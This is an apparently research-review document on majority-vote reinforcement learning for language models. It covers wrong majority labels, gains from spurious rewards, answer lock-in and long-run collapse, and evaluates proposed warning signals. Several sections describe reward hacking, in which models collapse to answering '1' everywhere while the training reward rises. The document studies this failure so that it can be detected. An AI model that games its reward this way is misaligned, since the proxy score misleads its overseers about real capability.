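In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the main comparison covered 164 of the 256 questions, and 76 of those had wrong majorities. About 88 questions in the whole batch had correct majorities, which accounts for the rest of the 164, so the 92 omitted questions appear to have had no correct rollout. If so, the comparison left out more than half of the batch's wrong majorities, including those on the hardest questions.

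Wilson and colleagues repeated the calculation with all 256 questions. The large-batch cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75, and the majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update. The actual update therefore pointed about 28 degrees away from the gold update, instead of 22. The extra questions also pushed the model further along the gold direction, perhaps because they too rewarded complete, readable answers.

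So the omission doesn't overturn the result for the batch, but it limits what we can conclude about the omitted questions. If a model gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts, 16 rollouts will usually contain no correct one, and majority-vote training may make that answer even rarer. A comparison with the gold update won't show this loss because the gold update is zero when no rollout is correct.

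### Models that improve with random rewards

Better scores after training on wrong labels don't prove that the labels contained useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or no connection to the right answer. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 24.1 with incorrect labels. Rewards based on correct labels raised it by 29.1 points, so the gain from random rewards was almost three quarters as large.

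A random reward favours no response on average, so the improvement must have another source. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to the clipping in GRPO, which can strengthen habits the model learned in pretraining. One such habit in Qwen models is writing code while reasoning, without running it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the paper, reports that the share of responses using code rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent with spurious rewards, and that more frequent code use correlated with higher accuracy.

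*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how clipping can do this. Suppose the clipping range is 20 percent either way. A token with probability 0.5 can rise above its upper limit of 0.6 or fall below its lower limit of 0.4, and the effects roughly cancel. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, so on balance the updates make the token more likely.

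They think this mostly strengthens memorized answers. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time and answered 53.6 percent of the questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer test, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, but random rewards and wrong majority labels produced little or no reliable gain. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, so the contrast can't be attributed to memorization alone. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only raised the model to the accuracy it already had without the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds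 each question.

Later papers disagree about memorization. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training questions don't overlap with the data used for Qwen2.5-Math and that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. But the model could still have memorized the test answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for the mechanism that retrieves memorized answers. It treats questions that go from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it assumes part of the memorization it sets out to explain.

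This matters for Wilson and colleagues' training runs, which used a Qwen base model and had no random-reward run for comparison. They checked that almost none of the test problems were in their training set, but Qwen may have seen them in pretraining, so some of the 13 repaired majorities could be recalled answers. The gradient measurements are harder to explain this way, because clipping has no effect at the point where they were taken and two of the five models were Llama.

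Random rewards also can't account for all the gains from majority voting. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 or lowered it. Majority-vote training in *TTRL* raised the same model's accuracy on that test by 15 points. That run trained on the test questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model evidently learned something from the votes that it didn't learn from random rewards.

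### When the same questions return

Wilson and colleagues' argument is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that many individual questions degraded, because their runs differed in ways that matter to the theory. Lin and colleagues appear to have used 8 questions per step, while Wilson and colleagues used 256. With 8 questions per step, a question's own gradient accounts for almost 30 percent of the change in its output on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model whose performance fell the most in Lin and colleagues' study.

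Their runs also returned to every question at least 30 times. If a wrong label stays the same, each pass adds much the same error again, so later passes don't help the errors cancel. The relevant number in Proposition 2 is then closer to the number of different questions than to the total number of visits. With 30 questions, 30 percent wrong labels and the other values from the earlier example, the misdirection would be about 0.44 however many passes the run made. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do worse when training revisits the same questions.

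Experiments by He and colleagues seem at first to contradict this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 questions. Every run lasted 600 steps of 32 questions, so the model saw each question 600 times in the smallest subset and about once in the largest. The runs on 32 and 128 questions remained stable, but those on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 questions held across three random seeds.

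He et al. suggest that a model can overfit a few questions without changing its general behaviour. They found that after 600 steps on 32 questions, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 questions. The reward also helps explain the small divergence, because a unanimous vote produces no advantage. The model's sampled answers soon agreed on nearly all 32 questions, so little remained to drive further updates. A larger set takes longer to reach that point.

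A stable run can still reinforce wrong answers on its training questions. That happened in the previous section's run on 32 questions with wrong majorities, although the model improved on tests it had not seen. Because it was a Qwen base model, better formatting or the effects seen with random rewards may explain part of that improvement. Either way, the harm was largely limited to the 32 training questions, and it would have counted in full if they had been the test.

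In another comparison, He and colleagues trained the same model with 40 questions per step on either the 40 questions of AMC 2023 or the full DAPO set. Training on AMC improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024 without a collapse, while training on DAPO raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Fresh questions give errors more chance to cancel, but they don't guarantee a good outcome. These runs used much smaller batches than those of Wilson and colleagues and continued for hundreds of steps, far beyond the 20 steps over which majority-vote and gold updates stayed close.

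## How accuracy falls in long training runs

Wilson and colleagues compared majority-vote and gold updates over 20 training steps. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for up to 1,200 steps with Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), their version of the majority-vote loop. On the DAPO questions, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with gold rewards. Then it fell sharply, and by step 1,200 the model was answering "1" to every question.

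### The SRT runs

The researchers ran SRT on three training sets, with 16 questions per step and 32 rollouts per question, and tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. They used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to discourage drift from the base model. The step counts below are calculated from the batch size.

| Training questions | Number | Steps per pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
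| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | 57 | No fall in 10 passes, or about 570 steps |
| MATH | 12,000 | 750 | A fall after more than 2 passes, or 1,500 steps |
| DAPO | 17,398 | 1,087 | A peak at 400 to 600 steps, then a fall |

The AIME run matched or beat training with gold rewards throughout, but it ended at about the step where the DAPO run peaked, so it can't show what longer training on those problems would do. For the MATH run, the main text reports a collapse after two passes, while the appendix describes gains similar to those from gold rewards on every test. Both could be right if the plotted run stopped before the collapse.

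On DAPO, accuracy on all three tests peaked at nearly the same step and then fell. With gold rewards, the same model kept improving slowly on the same questions, so the majority-vote reward must have caused the fall. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with different pretraining, behaved much the same way. It collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the old AIME problems.

As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the average per-token KL divergence between the trained model and the base model both jumped. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought that training had suddenly started to go very well. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score on a proxy for the goal while getting worse at the goal itself.

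Two examples show how the model's responses deteriorated. One question asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The base model began by noting that the square root of 2023 is about 44.98, a sensible first step towards the answer, 8. After 1,200 steps of SRT, the whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a final answer of 1. Another question asked for the value of 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ + … + 18³ − 17³. The base model tried to solve it with code but gave 4046 instead of 3159. The trained model wrote "drained", gave 1 as its answer and added a few stray words.

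*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise and fall in smaller models trained on 7,500 MATH problems. Its results table gives the best checkpoint for any method that later collapsed. The figures below are averages over nine tests, five in mathematics and the rest in coding, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Majority-vote reward, best checkpoint | Gold reward |
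|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.9% |

At its best checkpoint, majority voting achieved 75 to 83 percent of the gain from gold rewards, but finding that checkpoint required a validation set with true answers. Someone without those answers who trained to the end would have got a much worse model.

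### Two ways to agree

A model can earn the full majority-vote reward on a batch of 16 questions in two ways. It can settle on a separate answer for each question, some right and some wrong. This is lock-in on many questions at once, and the 512 rollouts in the batch would contain up to 16 different answers. Or it can give the same answer, such as 1, to all 16 questions. Every vote is unanimous in both cases, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

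Lock-in is clear when Ye and colleagues train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on test questions with majority-vote rewards. They report single-response accuracy and pass@k, the fraction of questions on which at least one of $k$ responses is right.

| Test | Single response right | At least one response right |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (16 responses) | 6.9% → 6.7% | 23.3% → 6.7% |
| AIME 2025 (16 responses) | 0.4% → 0.0% | 6.7% → 0.0% |
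| AMC (8 responses) | 17.5% → 21.1% | 49.4% → 31.3% |
| MATH-500 (4 responses) | 44.4% → 52.5% | 65.0% → 57.8% |
| GSM8K (4 responses) | 68.8% → 85.8% | 86.9% → 89.0% |

On AIME 2024, single-response accuracy hardly changed, but the number of questions the model answered correctly at least once fell from seven to two out of 30. After training, single-response accuracy equaled the share of questions with at least one right answer, so all 16 responses to those two questions were right and every response to the other 28 was wrong. On AMC, the number of questions with at least one right answer fell from 41 to 26 out of 83, even as average accuracy rose.

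Ye and colleagues describe this as a fall in average accuracy from 36.9 to 35.1 percent, but those figures average single-response accuracy and pass@k together. Across the five tests, mean single-response accuracy rose from 27.6 to 33.2 percent, and only pass@k fell. The model had not collapsed, because it had become more accurate on average even though it lost some correct answers it used to find occasionally.

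Ye and colleagues also counted the distinct final answers in each batch during the longer runs on the 7,500 MATH problems. The count dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model was giving the same answer to every problem in a batch, and then to every problem in one batch after another. Lock-in alone would not explain this drop, because it would leave roughly as many distinct answers as there are distinct majority answers, and wrong answers to different problems usually differ.

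### Why a shared answer earns the maximum

A model earns the maximum majority-vote reward whether it gives every question the same answer or settles on a separate answer for each question. The KL penalty is slightly lower for separate answers.

To see this, take a question on which the base model gives its majority answer with probability 0.2 and the answer 1 with probability 0.02. The cheapest way to make the model always give an answer that had probability $p$ is to keep the reasoning that used to lead there and drop the rest. This costs a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. If the label has moved to the new answer, the objective is then worth

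$$1-\beta\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

With $\beta=0.001$, a model that always gives the majority answer gets a reward of 0.9984, and one that always answers 1 gets 0.9961. Both are far above the reward of about 0.2 that the model gets before training, and the difference between them is too small to matter much.

A model that gives the same answer to every question, such as 1, agrees with itself even on questions it has never seen. Otherwise, it has to reach the same result each time by reasoning, which is hard if the question is hard. Shafayat and colleagues therefore expect models to settle on a single answer when doing so is easier to learn than the mathematics.

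A small calculation suggests how such a habit could take over. Suppose that in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its responses, the model answers 1 regardless of the question, and otherwise it answers as before. If the leading ordinary answer to a question used to have a share $s$, it now has $(1-\varepsilon)s$. Leaving aside ordinary responses that happen to end in 1, the answer 1 wins the vote in a large batch when

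$$s<\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

| Responses that answer 1 by habit | 1 wins on questions whose leading answer had a share below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |

The update strengthens the habit on questions where 1 wins the vote and weakens it on the others. At first, 1 wins only on questions with widely scattered answers. If those questions are common enough for the habit to grow, 1 wins on more questions and the habit grows faster. Once the model answers 1 more than half the time, 1 wins even on questions that the model used to get right every time. The updates favouring 1 also point in a similar direction across questions, because they all raise the probability of the same final token, whereas an update favouring 24 on one question does little for 7 on another.

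This would explain why the reward jumps suddenly rather than rising gradually. It also fits with the collapse coming earlier on DAPO than on MATH, because harder questions have more scattered answers and so smaller leading shares. But it doesn't explain the timing within a run. Sharpening raises the leading shares on ordinary questions, which should make it harder for a shared answer to get started as training goes on. Something must strengthen the habit during the hundreds of steps before the fall, but the calculation doesn't identify it.

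### Whether lock-in leads to collapse

Collapse is more than the sum of many locked questions. Zhang and colleagues explain it in roughly those terms, using their proposition about single questions. But a model that obeyed the proposition would settle on an answer to each question separately, such as 22 for the divisors of 360 and some other number for the next question. The proposition does not explain why a model would give the same number to both, or do worse on tests it had never trained on.

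The timing of the DAPO run also counts against this view. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at most 55 percent of the way through one pass. If a pass visits each question once, the fall began before the model had voted on any question twice. Repeated votes therefore can't have locked in its answers to individual questions by then, and one small update is not enough to do so. Instead, the model's answers may have become more likely to agree with each other in general, including on questions it hadn't yet seen.

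Accuracy stayed high, however, when Shafayat and colleagues trained on AIME 2024 itself, even though the model ended up giving a single answer to nearly every question. As in the stable runs on small subsets of DAPO, the votes soon became unanimous, which left little to drive further updates. On a large set, new questions keep producing split votes, so the updates keep pushing the model toward agreement.

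On this evidence, lock-in looks more like an alternative to a shared answer than a step towards it. In the calculation above, a question locked on its own answer is the last to switch to the shared answer, 1, because 1 can't win the vote there until it makes up half of all responses. But this protection is limited. When Ye and colleagues extended their MATH training to 10 passes, so that the model was trained on every question repeatedly, majority voting still ended in trivial answers with near-zero accuracy. A direct test would follow the same questions from their first unanimous vote to the collapse and check whether those that locked early switched last.

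### Sound reasoning with the wrong ending

Collapse can look different from one run to another. In the SRT run, the text before the answer turned into nearly random tokens and the average KL divergence jumped, but in the 10-pass runs of Ye and colleagues, majority voting collapsed with a low KL divergence.

Ye and colleagues measured divergence from the base model separately for the tokens of the final answer and for the reasoning before it. Under majority-vote training, divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. Much of the reasoning stayed close to what the base model would have written, and the damage was concentrated in the few tokens at the end.

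Averaging the divergence over all tokens can hide this change in the model's answers. Suppose a response has 400 tokens, one of which is the answer, and the probability of answering "1" rises from 2 percent to nearly 100 percent. The divergence on that token is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. Averaged over the whole response, it is only about 0.01 per token, even though the model now gets almost every question wrong.

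The shortcut of giving every question the same answer is available partly because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. When a rollout wins the vote with an answer of 1, the update reinforces the answer token along with the reasoning. That token stays the same across questions even though the reasoning changes. Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving the answer tokens out of the update. The collapse did not occur, but it returned when they put the tokens back.

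It is less clear why the SRT model also lost its reasoning. A sensible derivation followed by 1 would earn the same majority-vote reward as nonsense followed by 1. But once the answer no longer depends on the reasoning, the vote can't penalize bad reasoning, and only the weak KL penalty favours coherent text. The two papers also used different models, questions and versions of the penalty (SRT subtracts it from the reward, while Ye and colleagues put it in the training objective), any of which could explain the difference.

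### Other rewards and other settings

The rise and fall is not peculiar to voting. He and colleagues found it with different intrinsic rewards, which then failed in different ways. Ye and colleagues saw the same variety in their 10-pass runs:

| Reward | How the run failed |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty (the model's confidence in its own tokens) | Confident repetition, with a jump in KL divergence and almost no variety left in the output |
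| CoReward (agreement across rewordings of a question) | A drift towards very uncertain, varied output |
| Majority vote | A trivial shared answer, with high agreement and low KL divergence |

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar contrast on MATH and a set of science questions. With majority-vote rewards, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, and it did so on both sets. Qwen2.5-3B made temporary gains on the science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting. Some of the same models tolerated moderate numbers of wrong labels when trained with an answer key, so wrong labels alone don't explain these failures. Unlike the fixed errors in an answer key, a majority label changes with the model and can come to reward whatever the model has started to repeat.

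He et al. conclude that tuning the training settings affects when a model collapses but not whether it does. This can't be true of every possible setting, because a model with a learning rate of zero never collapses, and neither does one held very close to its starting point. The more interesting claim is that any setting that allows useful learning will eventually allow a collapse.

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives some reason to doubt even that. The base model from before puts 20 percent on its majority answer and 2 percent on the answer 1. With the reference fixed and $\beta=0.3$, winning every vote would raise the majority answer to about 88 percent. If 1 won every vote instead, it would rise only to 36 percent. For 1 to pass one half, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.26, and SRT used a value more than 250 times smaller than that. In theory, a penalty could therefore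 allow considerable sharpening and still stop a rare answer from taking over.

A real run might not behave this way. A penalty that strong would also limit improvements that need large changes to the text, such as teaching a base model to finish its responses properly, and much of the early gain seems to come from these improvements. An answer that is already common would be harder to stop. The calculation shows only that the form of the reward doesn't determine the outcome, so the claim has to rest on the settings that He and colleagues tried.

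Stable runs are the other possible evidence against it, but most of them are short. The SRT run on old AIME problems lasted about 570 steps, and the runs on small DAPO subsets lasted 600. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the easiest third of DAPO for three passes, or about 1,090 steps, without a collapse. The run on the full set failed well before that point, but they note that training on the easiest third could still collapse if it continued.

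The longest runs with a good outcome discussed so far are on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where two models improved over roughly 3,400 steps while three weaker ones got worse. The differences came from the models, which supports He and colleagues' claim that what a model knows at the start matters more than fine adjustments to the training. But it also means that for some models and questions, a collapse may be so far off that no one will train long enough to see it.

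A stronger starting model can delay the fall in accuracy without preventing it. When Ye and colleagues used Qwen3-14B-Base, majority voting no longer collapsed early, but accuracy still declined late in the run. Shafayat and colleagues, however, had found the same model stable on a larger set of MATH problems.

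## Whether early gains predict a later collapse

Early gains do not show that a majority-vote run will avoid a later collapse. Runs that later collapsed often improved at first about as fast as runs with gold rewards. Some other measurements change before accuracy falls, but the published tests don't show that they can predict a collapse in a new majority-vote run. Models that take longer to collapse seem to gain more from gold rewards, so the time of collapse may help predict those gains. But that time is known only after a run has collapsed, so it can't be used to predict whether a run that is going well will later fail.

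### Early slopes in runs that held and runs that fell

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat gold rewards on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, but accuracy in the majority-vote run later fell. Self-Rewarded Training showed the same pattern on DAPO. In the comparison between the 40 AMC questions and the full DAPO set, both majority-vote runs improved at first, but only the AMC run kept its gains.

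Better formatting and sharpening raise a model's scores whether or not it later drifts towards giving the same answer to every question. A lack of early gains may be more informative than their presence. The 8-billion-parameter Llama base model failed by step 40, while the version fine-tuned on worked responses improved before it collapsed. But these are only two models, and both collapsed.

Whether a run counts as stable also depends on when it stopped. With 8 rollouts per question, Qwen3-1.7B-Base completed a full pass through DAPO, about 270 steps, without collapsing. When He et al. combined the most stable settings they had found and trained for longer, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

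Perhaps the size of the early gain matters more than its presence. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports how much three models gained before their training reward levelled off, and how many steps that took. These runs used gold rewards and only eight training questions. Dividing the gains by the steps gives the average slopes below, in percentage points per 100 steps. The first two tests follow training on mathematics and the last two follow training on science. (SCP-Hard is a set of difficult science questions.)

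| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | SCP-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.8 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.6 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 |

In the paper's main comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the only model with lasting gains from majority-vote rewards. It had the lowest slope on three of these tests and the highest on the fourth, so a steep early gain is not a good sign, but it doesn't reliably predict a collapse either. The comparison is rough because learning curves usually flatten. The Qwen model's average slope over its 302 steps on mathematics will tend to be lower than Llama's over 55 steps, even if both started equally fast.

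### Signals other than accuracy

Researchers have proposed or tracked several other measurements.

| Signal | Definition | Needs true answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Average fraction of rollouts that give the majority answer | No |
| Flip rate | Fraction of questions whose majority answer changed since the previous vote | No |
| Saturation step | First step at which the training reward reaches 99 percent of its maximum for the run | Yes, when the reward is a gold reward |
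| Reasoning faithfulness | Fraction of correct responses whose reasoning supports the answer, according to another model | Yes |
| Model Collapse Step | First step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent | Yes |

A warning sign must appear before the collapse. It must also be rare in runs that don't collapse, or most of its warnings will be false alarms.

A high vote share is not a reliable warning of collapse. When the same rollouts supply the votes and the updates, the average majority-vote reward equals the average vote share. On the full DAPO set, this reward seems to separate some models. It stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for the mathematics-specialized and distilled Qwen models, which held up best, and reached 1 for the ordinary base and instruction-tuned ones. But the reward also approached 1 in He and colleagues' run on 32 DAPO questions, which kept a high gold reward and didn't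 collapse. A rule that stopped training when the reward neared 1 would have stopped this run too.

Training reward can be a poor indicator of test accuracy. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, researchers replaced the true answers to some of 2,048 training questions with the model's most common wrong answer to each. With Llama on mathematics, the reward curves were nearly identical whether none or 90 percent of the labels were wrong, but test accuracy suffered once half or more were wrong.

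### Flip rate

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model doesn't change between two votes. If each vote has a chance $V$ of missing the model's most probable answer, the chance that the two votes disagree is

$$2V(1-V).$$

With 65 rollouts, $V$ is about 5 percent for a question that the model gets right 60 percent of the time, so the label changes on about one visit in ten. At 52 percent, $V$ is about 37 percent and the label changes on almost half of visits. A falling flip rate means that one answer is winning a larger share of the votes. Like any measure calculated from vote counts alone, the flip rate can't show whether that answer is right.

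Lin and colleagues call flip rate a leading indicator. They tracked it for three models on four tests, averaging over five runs. The flip rate peaked while the majority answers were still unstable, then fell before pass@1 dropped. They add that the models' pass@1 curves stayed close together while the flip rate was high and separated only after it fell. That claim is hard to reconcile with the models' starting scores on MATH-500, which range from 43.9 to 77.2 percent.

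These runs also don't test whether flip rate predicts collapse. The listed pass@1 was higher after ordinary majority-vote training than before in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test, and zero both times in the twelfth, Llama on AIME 2025. These scores may come from checkpoints before a fall. But if they are final scores, accuracy at most fell from a peak without going below its starting level, and the flip rate was a sign of lock-in on individual questions.

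To separate harmless settling from harmful settling, Lin and colleagues record whether a question's flip rate, averaged over its last five votes, has ever exceeded 0.3. They reason that a correct answer usually leads from the start, while a wrong one has to take over. But a correct answer can also win a contested vote. In the divisor example, 24 and 22 might swap places several times before the vote settles on 24. The rule may also miss a wrong answer that leads from the start, so their training method reduces the reward on some questions that were never contested, in case they are stuck on one. They don't report how many of the questions contested early ended up right, so readers can't judge how often the rule raises a false alarm.

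The threshold of 0.3 gave the best results in a sweep on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and MATH-500, and the main results include the same model and dataset. Over five votes, the flip rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so any threshold from 0.2 to just under 0.4 requires at least two changes in the last five votes. If the program votes on each question once per pass, as it presumably does, it needs five passes to collect those votes. On MATH-500, the extinction window lasts only about ten passes.

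Another experiment compared ordinary majority-vote training with several modified versions on AMC and MATH-500, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The flip-rate curves differed sharply, but final pass@1 was nearly the same. On AMC, the full modified method scored 53.8 percent and ordinary training scored 52.4, a difference of about one question in 83. Lin and colleagues take the timing as causal evidence that controlling the flip rate helps. The results seem to be at least as good evidence that runs with very different flip rates can end at almost the same accuracy. Lin and colleagues also warn that the signal is unreliable when a model starts near zero and that settings tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

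### Reward saturation and faithful reasoning

According to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, models that generalize have a long period in which training reward and test accuracy rise together, while models that memorize reach their maximum reward quickly. With eight training questions and gold rewards, Llama models reached their maximum after 29 to 61 steps across mathematics, science and graph problems, while Qwen models took 150 to 302 steps. The Llama models were also less tolerant of wrong labels and did badly with majority-vote rewards.

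The saturation step can only be identified after the run ends, because it depends on the highest reward the run ever reaches. At step 55, a final plateau can't be distinguished from a pause. The boundary between fast and slow is also unclear. The paper counts Qwen2.5-Math-7B on graph problems, at 150 steps, among the rapid cases, but Qwen2.5-1.5B on science, at 161 steps, among the slow ones. There are only eight model-subject pairings, and they don't include Qwen2.5-3B on science, which gained and then collapsed under majority voting. The run on 32 DAPO questions is again a false alarm, since its reward rose quickly to the maximum but the model did not collapse.

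The paper attributes rapid saturation to unfaithful reasoning. Another language model judged whether each response contained the information needed to justify its answer and was logically consistent with it. On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct responses passed than Qwen's. On science, nearly all the models' correct responses passed, and on graph problems Llama did about as well as Qwen. Llama generalized poorly in all three subjects, so the share of faithful responses separates the models only in mathematics. The variety among faithful responses was highest for the best model in all three subjects, but the researchers arrived at this combined measure after seeing which models did well, and they measured it in runs with gold rewards.

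They tested part of the explanation by changing the model. They started from Llama-3.2-3B, either as released or after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, and fine-tuned each version on 43,500 problems with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. In the majority-vote runs that followed, the versions trained on full reasoning took longer to saturate and improved on the tests, with the further-pretrained version improving most. The standard instruction-tuned model stayed flat or got worse. This is better evidence than a comparison between Llama and Qwen because all the versions share an architecture. However, training on full reasoning may also change a model's accuracy, formatting and response length, any of which could affect the votes.

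### What the time of collapse reveals

He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the point in majority-vote training at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. This threshold is extreme, since in a batch of 32 questions with 8 rollouts each, at most 2 of the 256 rewards can be right. Rewards that are right by luck also count, so to fall below the threshold, the model must give the same wrong answer in almost every rollout for a question, and do so on almost every question. Accuracy has usually been falling for a while by then.

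One experiment compared seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Each model was trained on DAPO with majority-vote rewards until it collapsed and, in a separate run, with gold rewards for one pass. Models that collapsed later under majority-vote rewards gained more on AIME 2024 from gold rewards, and the correlation was strong. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains at least as well as the gap between its pass@256 and pass@1 before training.

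The measure predicts a model's trainability from its collapse. It could help someone rank candidate models for training with an answer key, but it can't help during a majority-vote run because the run has to fail before anyone can take the measurement.

The evidence for the ranking is also thin. At the settings that caused the fastest collapse, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Because three collapsed much earlier than the other four, any measure that separated the weak group from the strong one might show a high correlation. The gains come from a thirty-question test, and there was no second set of models to check the result against. In the separate comparison of model sizes, Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than Qwen3-4B-Base. If the rule applies there too, the smaller model should gain more from gold rewards, which would be surprising and a good test of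 the rule.

The method uses fewer tokens than a full set of gold-reward runs, though the saving may be smaller than He and colleagues claim. They estimate 1.19 billion tokens for the seven collapses and 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many, for seven passes through DAPO with gold rewards. The first figure is based on 32 questions per step, but the paper's default is 64. With 64, the collapses would take 2.37 billion tokens, and the gold-reward runs would take only 2.8 times as many. The paper also says that the method needs no true answers, but its formula for reward accuracy compares each majority-vote reward with the gold reward. The run on 32 questions shows that a high majority-vote reward can't replace this comparison.

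In the abstract of the conference version, He and colleagues write that "collapse timing [is] determined by model prior rather than engineering choices", where the prior is what the model knows before training. Their tuning experiments support the weaker claim that the order in which the seven models collapsed stayed fairly stable across settings, even though the timing changed. With 32 rollouts per question, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220, while with 8 or fewer it completed the full pass without collapsing. When they updated the model separately for each question in a batch instead of once for all 64, it collapsed within 20 steps. A collapse at step 150 therefore means little unless it is compared with results from other models trained the same way.

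### Forecasts on runs not used to set the rule

A convincing test would set a warning rule using some runs and then apply it unchanged to others. The closest example, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), does not use majority voting. It studies language-model agents that are rewarded for accurate predictions and can earn those rewards by becoming predictable. The paper uses four collapses to set a rule that warns when output entropy (a measure of variety) has fallen, the prediction score has reached 0.95, and length is close to its limit. With its thresholds unchanged, the rule caught all three held-out collapses of this kind, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and gave at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

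The samples are small, so exact 95 percent intervals allow a true detection rate as low as 29 percent and a false-alarm rate as high as 41 percent. But the procedure is the right one, and none of the signals for majority voting has been tested with it. The same researchers also recorded a guess in advance that weaker models would collapse earlier and the 8-billion-parameter model last. The 1.7-billion model did collapse first, at step 30, but the 8-billion model collapsed at step 65, before the 4-billion model at step 85. They now describe collapse as a race between learning the task and learning to be predictable, in which a larger model does both faster.

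For majority voting, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tries to predict collapse from how training on one question affects the others. Its theory starts from the fact that pushes towards a shared answer add up across questions. The theory matched simulations but underestimated collapse in trained models, where its predictions were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. That rule is hard to beat when most long runs fail, but it cannot help in choosing which run to stop. The theory's predictions were wrong partly because training eroded connections between questions that had initially protected the model, which made early measurements outdated.

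The same work found that collapse increased with the size of the training set and with the base model's entropy. This fits two of He and colleagues' results. Training on their small DAPO subsets stayed stable while training on the larger ones collapsed, and both base models in their four-model comparison began with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner. Training set size and initial entropy can both be measured before training starts, and may turn out to be useful warnings.

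Theory has given better predictions in a small controlled setting. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a model on 64 multiple-choice questions with majority-vote rewards while gradually changing the strength of exploration. It measured the strength at which a collapsed model recovered in two versions of the training. The ratio of these two strengths was 1.89 with one random seed and 2.13 with the other, close to the theoretical value of 2.07. Recovering from collapse took more exploration than preventing it, so over some range of exploration strengths a model could be either healthy or collapsed depending on its history. If long runs on harder questions behave this way, the timing of a collapse may depend on sampling luck, and no early measurement could predict the exact step.

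### What a small labelled set adds

A validation set is a group of questions with known answers that the training reward doesn't use. Even a very small one can detect a complete collapse. Suppose a model has been averaging 30 percent accuracy and gives one response to each of 20 validation questions. If its accuracy hasn't changed, the chance that every response is wrong is at most $0.7^{20}$, or about one in 1,250. A score of zero would therefore be a good reason to stop training, however high the majority-vote reward was.

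Detecting smaller losses requires more labeled questions. At 40 percent accuracy, one response to each of 100 questions gives a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between two independent measurements then has a standard error of about 7 points, so accuracy would have to fall by around 14 points to stand out from sampling noise. With 400 questions, a fall of 7 points would be enough. Testing the same questions each time and taking several responses to each makes the comparison more precise.

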